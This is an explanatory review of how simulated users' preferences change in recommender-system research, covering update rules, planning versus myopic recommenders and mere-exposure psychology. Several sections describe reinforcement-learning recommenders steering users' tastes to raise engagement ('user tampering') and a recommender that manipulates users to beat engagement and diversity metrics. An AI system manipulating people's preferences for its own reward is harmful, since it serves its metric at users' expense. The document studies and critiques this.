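# How simulated users change their preferences: exposure and opinion-dynamics models, and the evidence for them

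## Simulated users whose preferences can change

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person sees from a large catalogue, such as the next video or the top stories in a news feed. A simulated user is a program that takes the person's place. It represents tastes as numbers and uses them to determine its reactions to recommendations. In the models covered here, those numbers also change as the simulated user receives recommendations. Researchers use these models to study whether a recommender would steer real people, where steering means any change in a user's preferences caused by the choice of recommendations, whether or not anyone intended it. The results depend heavily on the formula the researcher uses to model preference change.

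### Two rounds by hand

A preference vector lists the strength of each of a user's interests. A user interested in cooking and politics might have the vector (0.6, 0.4), with cooking first. The catalogue holds three videos, each with a vector of the same form: a cooking lesson (1, 0), an election debate (0, 1) and a documentary about farm policy (0.5, 0.5). A video's value to the user is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value is 0.6 for the lesson, 0.5 for the documentary and 0.4 for the debate.

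In the first round, the recommender, which for now has access to the exact values, shows the two best videos, the lesson and the documentary. The user picks one at random, with higher odds for the more valuable one. With the settings explained below, the lesson has a 62% chance. Say the user watches the lesson. The recommender receives a reward of 0.6, the video's value, and the user's tastes move a fifth of the way toward the lesson, from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.68, 0.32).

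The second round repeats the procedure with the user's slightly changed preferences. The lesson is now worth 0.68, so the same two videos appear, and the chance that the user watches the lesson rises to 71%. If the user watches it again, the recommender receives a reward of 0.68 and the preference vector moves to (0.744, 0.256).

| Video | Item vector | Value at the start | After round one | After round two |
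|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | (1, 0) | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.744 |
| Farm-policy documentary | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Election debate | (0, 1) | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.256 |

The value the simulated user placed on the debate fell by 36%, even though the recommender never showed it. The recommender had no instruction to reduce interest in politics and simply showed what the user liked best, twice. The example is not evidence about people, because the drift came entirely from an invented rule that moves the user's tastes a fifth of the way toward the last video. If the rule instead made users tire of what they had just seen, the same recommender and catalogue would leave the user more interested in politics than before.

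### State, choice, update, reward

Every simulation of this kind has the same four parts, and published models differ in how they fill each one.

The first part is the user's state, the preference vector $u_t$ at round $t$. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) adds the user's belief about what the recommender will show in future. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) replaces the preference vector with the user's probabilities of clicking on an article from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Its "strong left" user starts at (0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

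A real recommender cannot observe users' preferences directly and has to estimate them from behaviour. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, which describes an open-source simulation package, therefore store users' actual preferences separately from the system's predictions of them. An apparent drift might then be an artefact of bad estimates. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, checked this by running their simulations once with estimated preferences and once with direct access to the true ones. The patterns were qualitatively the same, so the drift in their models comes from the users.

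The second part is the choice model, which turns preferences into behaviour. The simplest is a click probability for each item, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans. When the user faces a slate, meaning a list of items on screen, most models use the logit formula, also known as softmax:

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot x}}{\sum_{y \in s_t} e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot y}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the slate, $x$ is one item on it, $u_t \cdot x$ is the inner product from the example, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the better item. The user picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always picks the best item when $\beta$ is very large. The worked example used $\beta = 5$. Because the choice is random, two users who start out identical can end up with different preferences. If the user above had watched the documentary first, the preference vector would have moved to (0.58, 0.42). Carroll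 and colleagues use this formula with an extra factor for how common each item is in the slate.

*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a Google toolkit for building such simulations, makes the odds of a choice depend on distance instead of an inner product, so users are more likely to choose items closer to their interests. Under an inner product, a user whose preference vector doubles in length gets twice the value from the same item, so stronger tastes mean more engagement. Under a distance, no item can be worth more to a user than one that matches their interests exactly.

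The third part is the update rule, $u_{t+1} = f(u_t, s_t, x_t)$, which computes the next preference from the current preference $u_t$, the content shown $s_t$ and the item the user picked $x_t$. The rule includes both $s_t$ and $x_t$ because being shown an item (exposure) is not the same as clicking, watching or buying it (consumption). *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) records the slate the user could see separately from the choice the user made from it.

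Models differ on whether exposure to an item can change a user's preferences or only consumption can. In the demonstration user model of Mladenov and colleagues, only consumption counts. The user discovers an item's quality by consuming it, and their interests then move toward the item if the quality is good and away from it if the quality is bad. In Kasirzadeh and Evans, exposure is enough, since a recommendation from the opposing political side makes the user more likely to click on items from their own side afterwards. Curmei and colleagues state that their models do not separate the two. The choice matters for studying manipulation because, if exposure alone changes preferences, a recommender can steer users even with items they scroll past, rather than only with items they are willing to pick.

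The last part is the reward, the number the recommender tries to maximize. This is the recommender's reward, not the user's, and it is usually a count of clicks or some other measure of engagement. Carroll and colleagues point out that the standard measures do not penalize preference change. A system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged with its later recommendations.

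### Myopic and planning recommenders

A myopic recommender maximises only the reward of the next recommendation. A planning recommender maximises reward over many rounds, so it can accept a loss now for a gain later. It usually applies a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Planning recommenders are typically built with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run.

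The cooking example shows when a planner and a myopic recommender choose differently. In a simplified version, the recommender shows one video per round and the user always watches it. A run of lessons earns 0.6, 0.68, 0.744 and so on, while a run of debates earns 0.4, 0.52, 0.616. Lessons earn more in every round, so a planner has no reason to choose differently from a myopic recommender. If advertisers pay 30% more around debates and the update rule stays the same, debates earn 0.52, 0.676, 0.801 and 0.901 over four rounds, against 0.6, 0.68, 0.744 and 0.795 for lessons. A myopic recommender still starts with a lesson, but a planner that looks four rounds ahead starts with a debate, because four debates earn 2.90 in total and four lessons earn 2.82.

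A recommender can steer a user's tastes in two ways. It may change them as a by-product of serving the tastes the user already has, as in the two rounds worked by hand, or it may change them because the changed tastes earn more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans separate the two with a test that compares the recommender with one produced by the same learning process in a world where recommendations have no effect on the user's later preferences. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the original is exploiting its influence over the user, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. The myopic recommender in the example passes, even though its user's tastes drift, because it would also show the lesson to a user whose tastes were frozen. The planner with the advertising premium fails because it shows the debate, whereas with frozen tastes it would show the lesson, which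 would earn 0.6 every round compared with 0.52 for the debate.

A recommender can pass the test and still change users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender and a planner on the same simulated population, and both pushed users toward the same region of preference space, the planner much harder. Total engagement over each user's run was 7.49 with the planner and 5.71 with the myopic recommender. When they valued the same consumed items by the users' initial preferences, the total was −0.08 for the planner and 1.99 for the myopic recommender, so the planner's users consumed things that, on balance, they would not originally have wanted. It is doubtful how far this gap would carry over to other settings, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which steering users increases engagement.

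### Why researchers do not simply test on people

The most obvious obstacle to studying preference change in real people is that nobody can observe their preferences. Platforms record clicks and ratings, and economists treat choices as revealed preferences, but people choose inconsistently, and their answers to direct questions shift with the wording. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes three possible explanations when a recommender that keeps learning gets better at predicting its users: it may have learned about them, they may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. These explanations are hard to distinguish using only the click log. In a simulation, the researcher defines each user's preference vector and can inspect it directly.

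Recorded data also shows only how people responded to the recommendations they got. To study steering, researchers need to know how those people would have changed under a different recommender. Short user studies do not help much because participants often interact with the system only once, according to *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021). Academics rarely have access to a deployed platform, and long field experiments can be prohibitively expensive.

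Experiments on real users could also harm them. Testing whether a planning recommender would push people toward extreme views means exposing them to it for long enough that it could do so. Carroll and colleagues cite the risk of such side effects as a reason to train in simulation, and Lucherini and colleagues say that one advantage of simulation is that it avoids the ethical problems of experiments on real users.

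Researchers do run field experiments, which are clearly better than simulations for some questions but harder to control than they look. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary boost to one kind of video on a live platform. Users' responses to the boosted videos can enter the recommender's training data and alter what it shows after the boost ends, so the treatment can outlast the campaign. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) states that online experiments observe real behaviour but are limited by short observation windows and the platforms' own policies, while simulations can explore any scenario but rest on assumptions that may not hold outside them.

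Those assumptions vary a lot from study to study. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of algorithmic systems and found that 12 used software their authors had built for the purpose, and that each study of filter bubbles (the narrowing of what a person sees to more of the same) defined the term differently. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) say in *RecSim*, the announcement of Google's earlier toolkit, that the aim is to isolate one aspect of user behaviour and see how an algorithm handles it, and that faithfully reproducing all user behaviour is not an explicit goal. This approach is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it gives much weaker support for claims about how recommenders affect people.

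One response is to learn the user model from data instead of writing its rule by hand. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned simulator to supply the reward when training a recommender. In a separate test, the simulator plays the user for ten rounds to compare the total reward that different recommenders collect. To check that the simulator responds to a user's history, the researchers changed five-star ratings in that history to one star, and the predicted interest in related items fell sharply. This shows that the simulator uses the history, but not whether it has captured a change in taste. A good predictor would lower its forecast in the same way for a user whose tastes never change, because the one-star ratings are evidence of those tastes. The paper presents the simulator as a stand-in for reward, not as an oracle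 for human behaviour.

### Four families of rule and two questions

Most studies of steering still write the update rule by hand. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), these rules usually come from psychology and from opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's views change as they interact. The rules fall into four families.

- In drift models, preferences move toward the items a user sees or consumes, as in the cooking example.
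- In averaging models, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of the present one and outside influences, in some versions with a permanent pull back to a fixed starting view, the innate opinion.
- In bounded-confidence models, a view influences the user only if it lies within a set distance of the user's own, the confidence bound.
- In repulsion models, content that the user dislikes pushes preferences away from itself.

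One question for each family of models is whether experiments on people support it. Curmei and colleagues argue that an update rule should start from an effect that psychologists have documented and should produce believable behaviour in simulation. A model would fail the believability requirement if its users ended up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their formulas would fit data from real recommenders.

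The second question is whether steering increases reward under the rule as it stands, or only because the researcher has added an assumption about reward, like the 30% advertising premium above. Both questions can be raised about the study by Carroll and colleagues. Its users adopt whatever tastes they expect to be more convenient, a theory from economics, and Curmei and colleagues object that the study does not discuss whether that theory is relevant to recommenders. Its planner could gain from steering because users with certain tastes chose less randomly than others, a difference Carroll and colleagues had set by hand.

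## Update rules that pull preferences toward consumed items

The simplest drift rule moves a user's preference vector a fixed fraction of the way toward each item. With $u_t$ for the current preference, $x_t$ for the item and $\gamma$ for a number between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,(x_t - u_t)$$

The cooking example used this rule with $\gamma = 0.2$. Curmei and colleagues use it to model mere exposure, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In their version, the user's preferences move toward every item the recommender shows, no matter how badly the user rates it.

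If the recommender keeps showing the same item $x$, each showing leaves a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the gap between the user and the item. After $t$ showings, the remaining gap is

$$u_t - x = (1-\gamma)^t\,(u_0 - x)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, 48% of the original gap is left after seven showings, 23% after 14 and 1% after 44.

Each step is proportional to the gap between the user's preference and the consumed item, so the items least like a user's current tastes move the user furthest. A devoted cook, for example, moves further after one boxing video than after another cooking video. Each new preference lies on the straight line between the old one and the item, so a user who starts out moderate can never become more extreme than the most extreme item in the catalogue.

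### Averages and rotations

The same rule can be written as $u_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)u_t + \gamma x_t$, which is an exponentially weighted moving average. Sanna Passino and colleagues (2021) used this form in a model of music listening that Curmei and colleagues describe. Each item stands for a genre, and the user's vector gives the probability of listening to each genre. The latest song has weight $\gamma$ in the user's preferences, the one before it has weight $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, and each earlier song's weight is smaller by a further factor of $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the user's initial preferences have a weight of only 0.5% after 50 songs.

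The two forms are algebraically identical but can be interpreted differently. A moving average can summarise what someone has listened to even if their tastes never changed. The mere-exposure model is a stronger claim, that hearing the songs changed the person's tastes. Curmei and colleagues note that the music model has no psychological account of why preferences change, and suggest that such an account would help researchers set $\gamma$, for instance by raising it when someone has music on in the background.

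In both versions $\gamma$ stays constant, so a user with ten years of history is as easy to move as a newcomer. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, also consider step sizes that shrink as $1/t$, which they relate to averaging over everything the user has consumed. If preferences are the plain average of past items, a user with a history of 50 items needs 50 showings of a new item to close half the gap and 150 to close three quarters of it. With a constant $\gamma$ of 0.1, any user needs about 7 and 13 showings. The choice of step size therefore determines whether a simulated recommender can still steer established users or only new ones.

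Lucherini and colleagues' T-RECS package instead rotates the user's vector toward the vector of each item the user picks. It uses spherical linear interpolation, which moves the vector along an arc. If each choice covers a fixed fraction of the remaining angle, the angle shrinks by the same $(1-\gamma)^t$ formula as the gap above.

The difference shows up partway through a change of taste. A user who starts out caring only about cooking, (1, 0), and moves toward politics, (0, 1), is at (0.5, 0.5) halfway along the straight line, where the best cooking or politics video is worth 0.5 to them. Halfway along the arc, the user is at (0.71, 0.71), and the same videos are worth 0.71. Users who follow the linear rule are harder to engage in the middle of a large change, so a recommender rewarded for engagement loses more reward by steering them. This extra loss comes entirely from the researcher's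 choice of geometry.

### Exposure or clicks

T-RECS moves a user's preferences only after the user chooses an item, so items the user passes over have no effect. If a user clicks on an item with probability $p$ and the linear rule applies only after a click, the expected movement per showing is $p\gamma$ times the gap. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a user who clicks one time in ten takes about 69 showings to halve the expected gap, compared with about seven for a user who clicks every time.

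Click probability usually falls as items get further from a user's tastes. The table shows how this affects steering, using invented click probabilities and $\gamma = 0.1$.

| Distance between user and item | Click probability | Movement if exposure is enough | Expected movement if only clicks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.02 |

If exposure alone shifts preferences, the most distant item has the largest effect, so showing the target content immediately changes a user's tastes fastest. If only clicked items shift preferences, the most distant item has the smallest effect, and steering works best through intermediate items that the user will still click on. The drift then speeds up as the user becomes more likely to click on the target. This assumption alone could determine whether a simulation shows gradual radicalisation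 or sudden conversion.

*Algorithmic Drift* (2024) simulates another kind of gate, in which users can ignore the recommendations completely. It measures how far the recommender moves users from their initial preferences.

Curmei and colleagues suggest that a more general model would give exposure and consumption separate strengths. If exposure alone closes 1% of the gap and a click closes a further 10%, then for an item with a 5% click probability, clicks contribute an average of 0.5% per showing, half as much as exposure. So even a weak exposure effect can account for most of the influence of content people dislike. In a simulation that sets this effect to zero, such content will hardly change anyone's preferences, whether or not it changes those of real people.

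### What different recommenders do to exposure-driven users

Curmei and colleagues ran the linear rule with $\gamma = 0.1$ against several recommenders. They placed 1,000 items at random around the origin of a two-dimensional preference space, and repeated the simulation with 5,000 items in eight dimensions. In each round, the recommender showed the user one item and the user rated it. The rating was the inner product of the user's and item's vectors plus noise, and the recommender used it to update its estimate of the user. The user's preferences then moved toward the item, with a little random noise added.

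One recommender picked items uniformly at random, and its users' preferences ended up near the origin, which is the average of the catalogue. Under the linear rule alone, the spread of long-run preferences would be about 23% as wide as the spread of the items. Random recommendations gradually replace a user's initial preferences under this rule, so they are not a baseline for a recommender with no influence. A user's preferences stay in place on average only if the recommended items average out to those preferences.

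A second recommender showed the same item every time, and preferences converged to that item. The greedy recommender, which always showed the item with the highest predicted rating, produced the same outcome even though it wasn't programmed to repeat items. Each time it showed the top item, that item became more attractive to the user, and eventually it showed only one item.

The last type of recommender selected items using the softmax formula, with $\beta$ now setting how strongly it favoured items with high predicted ratings. Under this recommender, users' preferences never settled and kept moving around the space of items. At $\beta = 1$ they moved quickly and stayed near the origin, while at $\beta = 3$ they moved more slowly and further from the origin, which means the users had stronger tastes.

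In eight dimensions, engagement (the average rating) was very high at $\beta = 5$, and even higher when $\gamma$ was larger. A recommender with the same settings therefore gets higher engagement from users who are easier to influence.

### When surprise drives the change

Curmei and colleagues also modelled operant conditioning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In their formula, users move toward content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. Writing $z_t$ for the surprise, the update is

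$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,|z_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(z_t)\,x_t - u_t\big), \qquad z_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the user's rating of the current item, $\bar r_t$ is an average of earlier ratings, weighted toward recent ones, and $\operatorname{sgn}(z_t)$ is 1 for a good surprise and −1 for a bad one. The paper prints the difference inside the arctangent in the opposite order, as $\bar r_t - r_t$. This must be an error, because it would drive users away from content that exceeded their expectations, which contradicts the paper's explanation and its account of the simulations.

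A bad surprise moves the user toward $-x_t$, the reverse of the item's vector. If the user already likes the item, a bad surprise therefore changes their preference much more than a good surprise of the same size. For example, a user whose preference is $0.9x_t$ is 0.1 item-lengths from $x_t$ and 1.9 item-lengths from $-x_t$, so the bad surprise moves them 19 times as far.

With a greedy recommender, this imbalance produces a cycle. The first item exceeds the user's expectation of zero, so the user moves toward it, rates it higher the next time and moves further. Eventually expectations catch up, and a random dip in the rating then counts as a disappointment and sharply reduces the user's interest. The recommender keeps showing the same item because the user's remaining preference still points toward it. Ratings fall faster than the average of past ratings, so each showing disappoints again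 until the user has almost no preferences left. Expectations then fade, another item happens to exceed them, and the cycle starts over.

The softmax recommenders often produced milder cycles, with larger and faster swings at higher $\beta$. When Curmei and colleagues combined both effects, users' preferences moved much as they did under exposure alone, but halving the strength of exposure brought the oscillations back. Under either effect, preferences moved within a narrower range when the model also pulled them toward a fixed baseline.

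Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillations in the psychological literature. They leave open whether this is because psychologists have never studied a stimulus that adapts as a recommender does or because the formula is wrong. They suggest that the formula could be repaired by weakening the response to bad surprises and letting old ratings fade from the user's expectations sooner. Their account of operant conditioning also has to assume that a change in behaviour reflects a change in preference. The original theory is about behaviour, and a rat that presses a lever more often need not have acquired a new preference.

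The two rules make different predictions that a platform could check. Under the exposure rule, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady even as the content changes, while under the surprise rule they should rise and fall in waves. Curmei and colleagues propose comparing such predictions with data from a deployed recommender as the last step of their method, but they did not carry out that step.

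### A recommender that keeps tastes moving

If users' preferences follow whatever they see, a recommender can exploit the movement itself. Curmei and colleagues built a "persistent" recommender to demonstrate this. It uses softmax but excludes every item that does not lie in the direction in which the user's estimated preferences have just moved:

$$P(x) \propto e^{\beta\, x\cdot \hat u_t} \ \text{ if } \ x\cdot(\hat u_t - \hat u_{t-1}) > 0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

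where $\hat u_t$ is the recommender's latest estimate. A user who has started to drift from cooking toward gardening will keep seeing items on the gardening side until the drift takes them somewhere else.

They compared the persistent recommender with ordinary softmax on engagement and on diversity, measured as the entropy of the items consumed, which is highest when a user's consumption is spread evenly over the catalogue. For users with fixed tastes, they prove that softmax achieves the highest possible entropy for any required average rating, so no recommender can beat it on both measures. The persistent recommender did worse than softmax on these users, as the theorem requires, but beat it on both measures for exposure-driven users with $\gamma = 0.1$.

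It does this by moving users around the catalogue faster. At each point the recommended items are close to the user's current tastes, which keeps ratings high, and over a long run the user passes through many different tastes, which raises entropy. The entropy of a whole run does not depend on the order of consumption. Someone who rotates through four genres every day scores the same as someone who watches only one genre for a month, then only the next, and so on, even though the second viewer does not watch a varied mix in any given month.

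Curmei and colleagues say that deliberately changing users' preferences is arguably undesirable and conclude that the two metrics cannot detect it. They wrote the persistent recommender's restriction by hand, so it did not learn to steer users, and they tested it in only two dimensions. The example still shows that a platform can improve both engagement and measured diversity by manipulating its users.

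### Interest that grows without limit

Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay within bounds under the rules above, for any mixture of exposure, surprise and a pull toward a baseline, as long as the strengths add up to at most 1. Each step moves the user's preferences toward an item, the mirror image of an item or the baseline, all of which are a finite distance away.

Some earlier models have no such limit. The simplest way to remove it is to drop the $-u_t$ from the linear rule, so that each showing adds a fraction of the item to the user's preferences, $u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma x_t$. If a user starts with no interest in an item of length 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the item is worth 10 to this user after 100 showings and 100 after 1,000. Under the linear rule, its value would approach 1.

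Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied a feedback loop in which a user's interest in an item can depend on the whole history of interactions. According to Lucherini and colleagues, the paper defines an echo chamber by the distance between initial and final interests, and a filter bubble by the speed of the change. Curmei and colleagues describe the model as similar to their own exposure rule, except that its preferences grow without bound under repeated recommendation.

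Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) modelled a recommender similar to matrix factorization, the standard method of inferring user and item vectors from a table of ratings. The simulated users' preferences gradually shift toward what the system recommends. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* reports that engagement in this model rises while preferences become less diverse. Curmei and colleagues place the model closer to operant conditioning and say that its argument that preferences become extreme relies on a proof that the recommender's estimates diverge.

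Curmei and colleagues doubt the formulas that predict unlimited interest in one type of content, because they find that prediction implausible. They also criticize the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, in which the recommender's estimate of a user directly changes the user's true preferences. An estimate can influence someone only through the content the recommender selects, so the model may have the causal path wrong.

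The first objection is reasonable, but bounding preferences does not by itself make a model believable. The unbounded models could be defended by treating preference numbers only as a device for predicting choices. With a logit choice model, infinite interest in an item then just means that the user picks it with a probability approaching 1. Such a user would still fail the believability requirement of Curmei and colleagues, but so do their own exposure-driven users when they face a greedy recommender, even though those users' preferences remain bounded. The randomness of the softmax recommender, or a baseline that pulls the user back, prevents this failure in their simulations.

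### A learner that assumes fixed tastes

A recommender that serves such users has to estimate preferences that change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* analyses this problem mathematically for a contextual bandit, a program that learns by recommending items and observing the ratings. It balances items it expects to do well (exploitation) against items it tries in order to learn more (exploration). The bandit in this paper assumes that each user has a fixed preference vector and fits it to all past ratings by least squares. However, the simulated user's preferences follow the linear rule, with steps that shrink over time. The paper justifies the shrinking steps by citing research on how early experiences shape preferences that later stabilise.

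One might expect the wrong assumption to leave the recommender with a permanently wrong estimate. In the long run it does not. The paper replaces the random process with differential equations that describe its average behaviour, and looks for resting points, where neither the user nor the estimate changes any more. At every resting point the estimate equals the user's true preferences, which satisfy

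$$u = \sum_k \pi_k(u)\, x_k$$

where $\pi_k(u)$ is the probability that the softmax recommender shows item $k$ to a user with preferences $u$. So the user's tastes equal the average of the catalogue, weighted by how often the recommender shows each item. The recommender becomes accurate because its recommendations and the user's tastes have come to match each other. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a recommender has left its users' tastes alone.

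The number of resting points depends on $\beta$. In a catalogue with one cooking video (1, 0) and one politics video (0, 1), the only resting point for $\beta$ up to 2 is an even split between the topics, and every user ends up there regardless of initial tastes. At $\beta = 3$, there are two more, one at about 93% cooking and one at about 93% politics. The even split is still a resting point, but even a slight imbalance now grows, and users end up at one of the other two. This contradicts the paper's claim that every resting point attracts users who start close enough to it.

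The paper's simulation includes a third item halfway between the first two. At $\beta = 7$, users with three different starting preferences all end up with the same preferences, but at $\beta = 8$ they end up with different ones. A small change in how strongly the recommender exploits its estimates can therefore determine whether initial preferences affect final ones. Initial preferences change in both cases, because a recommender that explores a lot moves everyone toward the same mixture, while one that exploits a lot turns a mild initial leaning into a strong preference.

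How fast the user changes relative to the recommender affects the path preferences take, but not the points where they can settle. When users changed slowly, the recommender's estimate followed them closely, and when they changed quickly it lagged, but in both simulations the paths appeared to end at the same point. Better tracking would not solve the problem, because even a softmax recommender that always knew the user's preferences perfectly would have the same resting points.

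This limits what to expect from recommenders designed for changing tastes. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) presents a bandit that estimates a separate matrix of user preferences for each time period, so its recommendations can adapt as preferences shift. This could well improve predictions, but if the recommendations cause part of the shift, the bandit will adapt to that part as readily as to any other change.

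### When users leave instead of changing

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), another successor to the bandit analysis, keeps users' tastes fixed and lets them decide how often to return. Each user belongs to either a majority or a niche group, and the recommender has to infer which from the user's features. A correct guess makes members of that user's group more likely to come back, and a wrong one makes them less likely to. The recommender learns faster than users change their habits.

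Because the majority visits more often, its data has more influence on the recommender. If the two groups have sufficiently similar features and the majority's share of users exceeds a threshold, the system tends toward keeping the majority and losing the niche group entirely. As niche users visit less, the recommender gets less data about them and serves those who remain even worse. Under other conditions both groups stay, and Shashidhar and colleagues prove that the recommender can never drive away both at once.

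They also fitted the model to logs from a commercial music platform with about 410 million interactions. Listeners with niche tastes left at disproportionate rates, which is consistent with the model. However, the test was partly synthetic, and these listeners may have left for other reasons.

The result makes preference drift harder to find in platform data. Suppose that 30% of plays come from niche listeners, and that poor recommendations make them halve their listening. Their share of all plays falls to about 18%, and the average play becomes more mainstream, although nobody's tastes have changed. To distinguish this from drift, a researcher would have to follow the same individuals over time and account for those who stopped listening.

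## What repeated exposure does to people's tastes

Psychological support for the linear drift rule comes from the mere exposure effect. Hundreds of experiments since 1968 leave little doubt that repetition can increase liking, but the measured change often differs from the one the rule describes.

### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeatedly perceiving something is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it, without any reward. His monograph opens with a newspaper story about a student who attended a course at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The classmates were hostile at first but later befriended the student. Zajonc used the story only as an illustration. Curmei and colleagues call it a classical experiment, although nobody controlled the conditions in the classroom.

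Zajonc ran three experiments with the same design. In one, 72 people saw invented seven-letter "Turkish" words for about two seconds at a time and pronounced them. Each person saw two of the 12 words 25 times, and the other pairs 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0 times. Zajonc then said the words were adjectives and asked participants to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Every word appeared at every frequency for some participants, so differences between frequencies could not arise just because some words sounded nicer than others. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them 5 to 25 times than from people who had seen them at most twice.

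Easier pronunciation might have explained this result, so another experiment used Chinese-like characters, which participants only looked at. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. The last experiment used yearbook photographs of men, and the effect appeared for 9 of the 12. It asked participants how much they might like each man, whereas the other two experiments asked them to guess a meaning.

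Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to two added about as much as going from 10 to 20. If someone has already seen an item $h$ times and sees it $n$ more times, the gain on a logarithmic curve is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{h+n}{h} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{n}{h}\right)$$

Ten more showings therefore have about 110 times as much effect on someone who has seen the item five times as on someone who has seen it 1,000 times. Zajonc used this argument to explain why an earlier experiment had found no effect for ordinary English words, which its participants had already met thousands of times.

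A constant $\gamma$ does not fit this pattern. With $\gamma = 0.1$, ten showings close 65% of the remaining gap, no matter how often the user has seen the item before. The shrinking steps that Dean and Morgenstern considered come closer. With those steps, if a user has already consumed $h$ items, a fraction $h/(h+n)$ of the gap remains after $n$ showings of a new item, and this fraction also depends only on $n/h$. The match is loose because $h$ includes everything the user has consumed, whereas Zajonc counted encounters with one item. Still, the comparison suggests that simulations with a constant $\gamma$ overstate how easily people's preferences change once they know the content well.

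Zajonc proposed that the effect occurs because people are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad happens. He tested this by measuring skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 14 people while they saw the invented words. Their reactions shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings. If exposure only reduced wariness, it would make unfamiliar content acceptable but would not make anyone enthusiastic about it.

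### Whether liking peaks

Zajonc left open whether more repetition eventually makes attitudes worse. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled 208 experiments from the two decades after the monograph and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in liking, under laboratory conditions designed to reveal the effect.

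In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) estimated how liking changes with repeated exposure, using 268 curves from 81 articles. They found a positive slope with a negative quadratic term, so liking after $n$ showings behaves like $a + bn - cn^2$, which rises, peaks at $n = b/(2c)$ and then falls. This inverted U appeared for all kinds of visual stimuli but not for sounds. It also appeared for exposures shorter than 10 seconds and longer than a minute, but not for those in between. They conclude that no existing theory accounts for the whole pattern.

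A negative quadratic term alone does not prove that liking falls, because a quadratic fitted to a rising logarithmic curve would also have one. But there is other evidence of a fall. *Mere exposure effect*, Bornstein and Craver Lemley's review of a literature of more than 400 studies, concludes that boredom limits the effect and that liking tends to decrease after many exposures. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work found reliable effects at about 10 exposures and reversals for some types of stimuli, especially at 30 or more.

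If liking peaked after a few dozen showings, the single item that a simulated greedy recommender settles on under the linear rule would lose its lead, and the recommender would have to switch to another.

### Competing items and unnoticed ones

In most of these experiments, people see some items more often than others, so the item they see most often also stands out. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that standing out accounts for much of the effect of exposure on liking. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when other characters in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Because these figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven also ran their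 own experiment, in which they varied relative exposure and the absolute number of showings independently. Relative exposure increased liking, while the absolute number had no significant effect.

The linear rule fits this result better than one might expect. Because the rule averages over what the user sees, a user who sees cooking videos three times out of four ends up near (0.75, 0.25), whether they see 100 videos or 1,000. The rule also implies that showing more of one thing lowers the value of everything else, as happened to the election debate in the cooking example. But an item that stands out in a slideshow may stop standing out once the slideshow ends, in which case the effect would not be a lasting change of taste.

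There is less agreement about content that people barely notice. Bornstein and Craver Lemley report stronger effects for stimuli that people perceive without awareness. But *Exposure Is Not Enough*, which reports a later experiment, points out that earlier studies had usually shown the unnoticed stimuli for less time, and Bornstein's meta-analysis had found that exposures under one second work better than longer ones. When the later experiment used equal durations, the effect appeared only when people were aware of the stimulus.

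Awareness does not require close attention, though. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, reproduced the effect in two studies of banner advertisements that people saw only incidentally. This gives some support to models in which users' tastes change even when they don't click, at least for items they notice as they scroll.

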